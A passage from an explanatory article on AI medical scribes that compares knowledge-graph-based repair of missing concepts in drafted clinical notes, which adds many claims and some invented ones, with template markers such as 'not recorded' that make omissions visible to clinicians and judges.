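The method of Hossain and colleagues has a model add a sentence for every missing concept, without needing answers from the clinician. It builds a knowledge graph from the transcript, listing medical concepts, the relations between them and where each came up. The repair step compares only the concepts with the draft, allowing for different wording, and gives the model the name of each missing concept with up to two passages that mention it.

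On the rehabilitation sessions, the share of the therapists' claims that appeared in the draft rose by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Roughly 73% to 82% of the gain, depending on the model, came from claims that the transcript supported. The list also helped, since the model recovered slightly fewer of the therapists' concepts when the researchers gave it the whole transcript without the list and asked it to add what was missing.

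The method added about 35 claims per note to recover about one of the therapist's, and the share of the draft's claims that matched the therapist's note fell from 26.3% to 22.0% on average. The clinician would have to read all the added claims, roughly nine of which may be inventions. The graph contained only 8% to 15% of the concepts in the therapists' notes, so it was a poor guide to what belonged in them. A safer design would show the clinician a short list of the missing concepts and let them choose which to add.

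### Marking what is unknown

More simply, the scribe can write "not recorded" wherever it lacks information the note should contain. The omission then appears as text that a clinician can see and a judge can check. Similar markers helped the models in tests by Fu and colleagues. The drafting software can add these markers because its template lists what belongs in the note, whereas a judge can't add them afterwards.

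In the chest-pain consultation with the inaudible answer, "allergies: asked, answer unclear" would have replaced the invented aspirin allergy. A required line for the working diagnosis would have exposed the missing gastroenteritis. "No known allergies" means somebody asked and the patient said no, so a scribe shouldn't write it when nobody raised the subject.

The scribe could still write "not recorded" when the patient did answer. This would also be an error, but the clinician can see it on the page, and a judge could catch it if asked whether the transcript contains an answer.

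The evidence for this approach is indirect. Fu and colleagues worked with poems, numbers and code. One of the better prompts at the scribe company Tortus let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown", but the same experiment changed several other things. A long template would fill the notes of short visits with "not recorded", and clinicians would soon stop reading those entries. The template would have to be limited to items that matter in almost every visit, such as allergies, current medicines, the working diagnosis and follow-up. Like a clinician's checklist, it wouldn't help with remarks that nobody anticipated.
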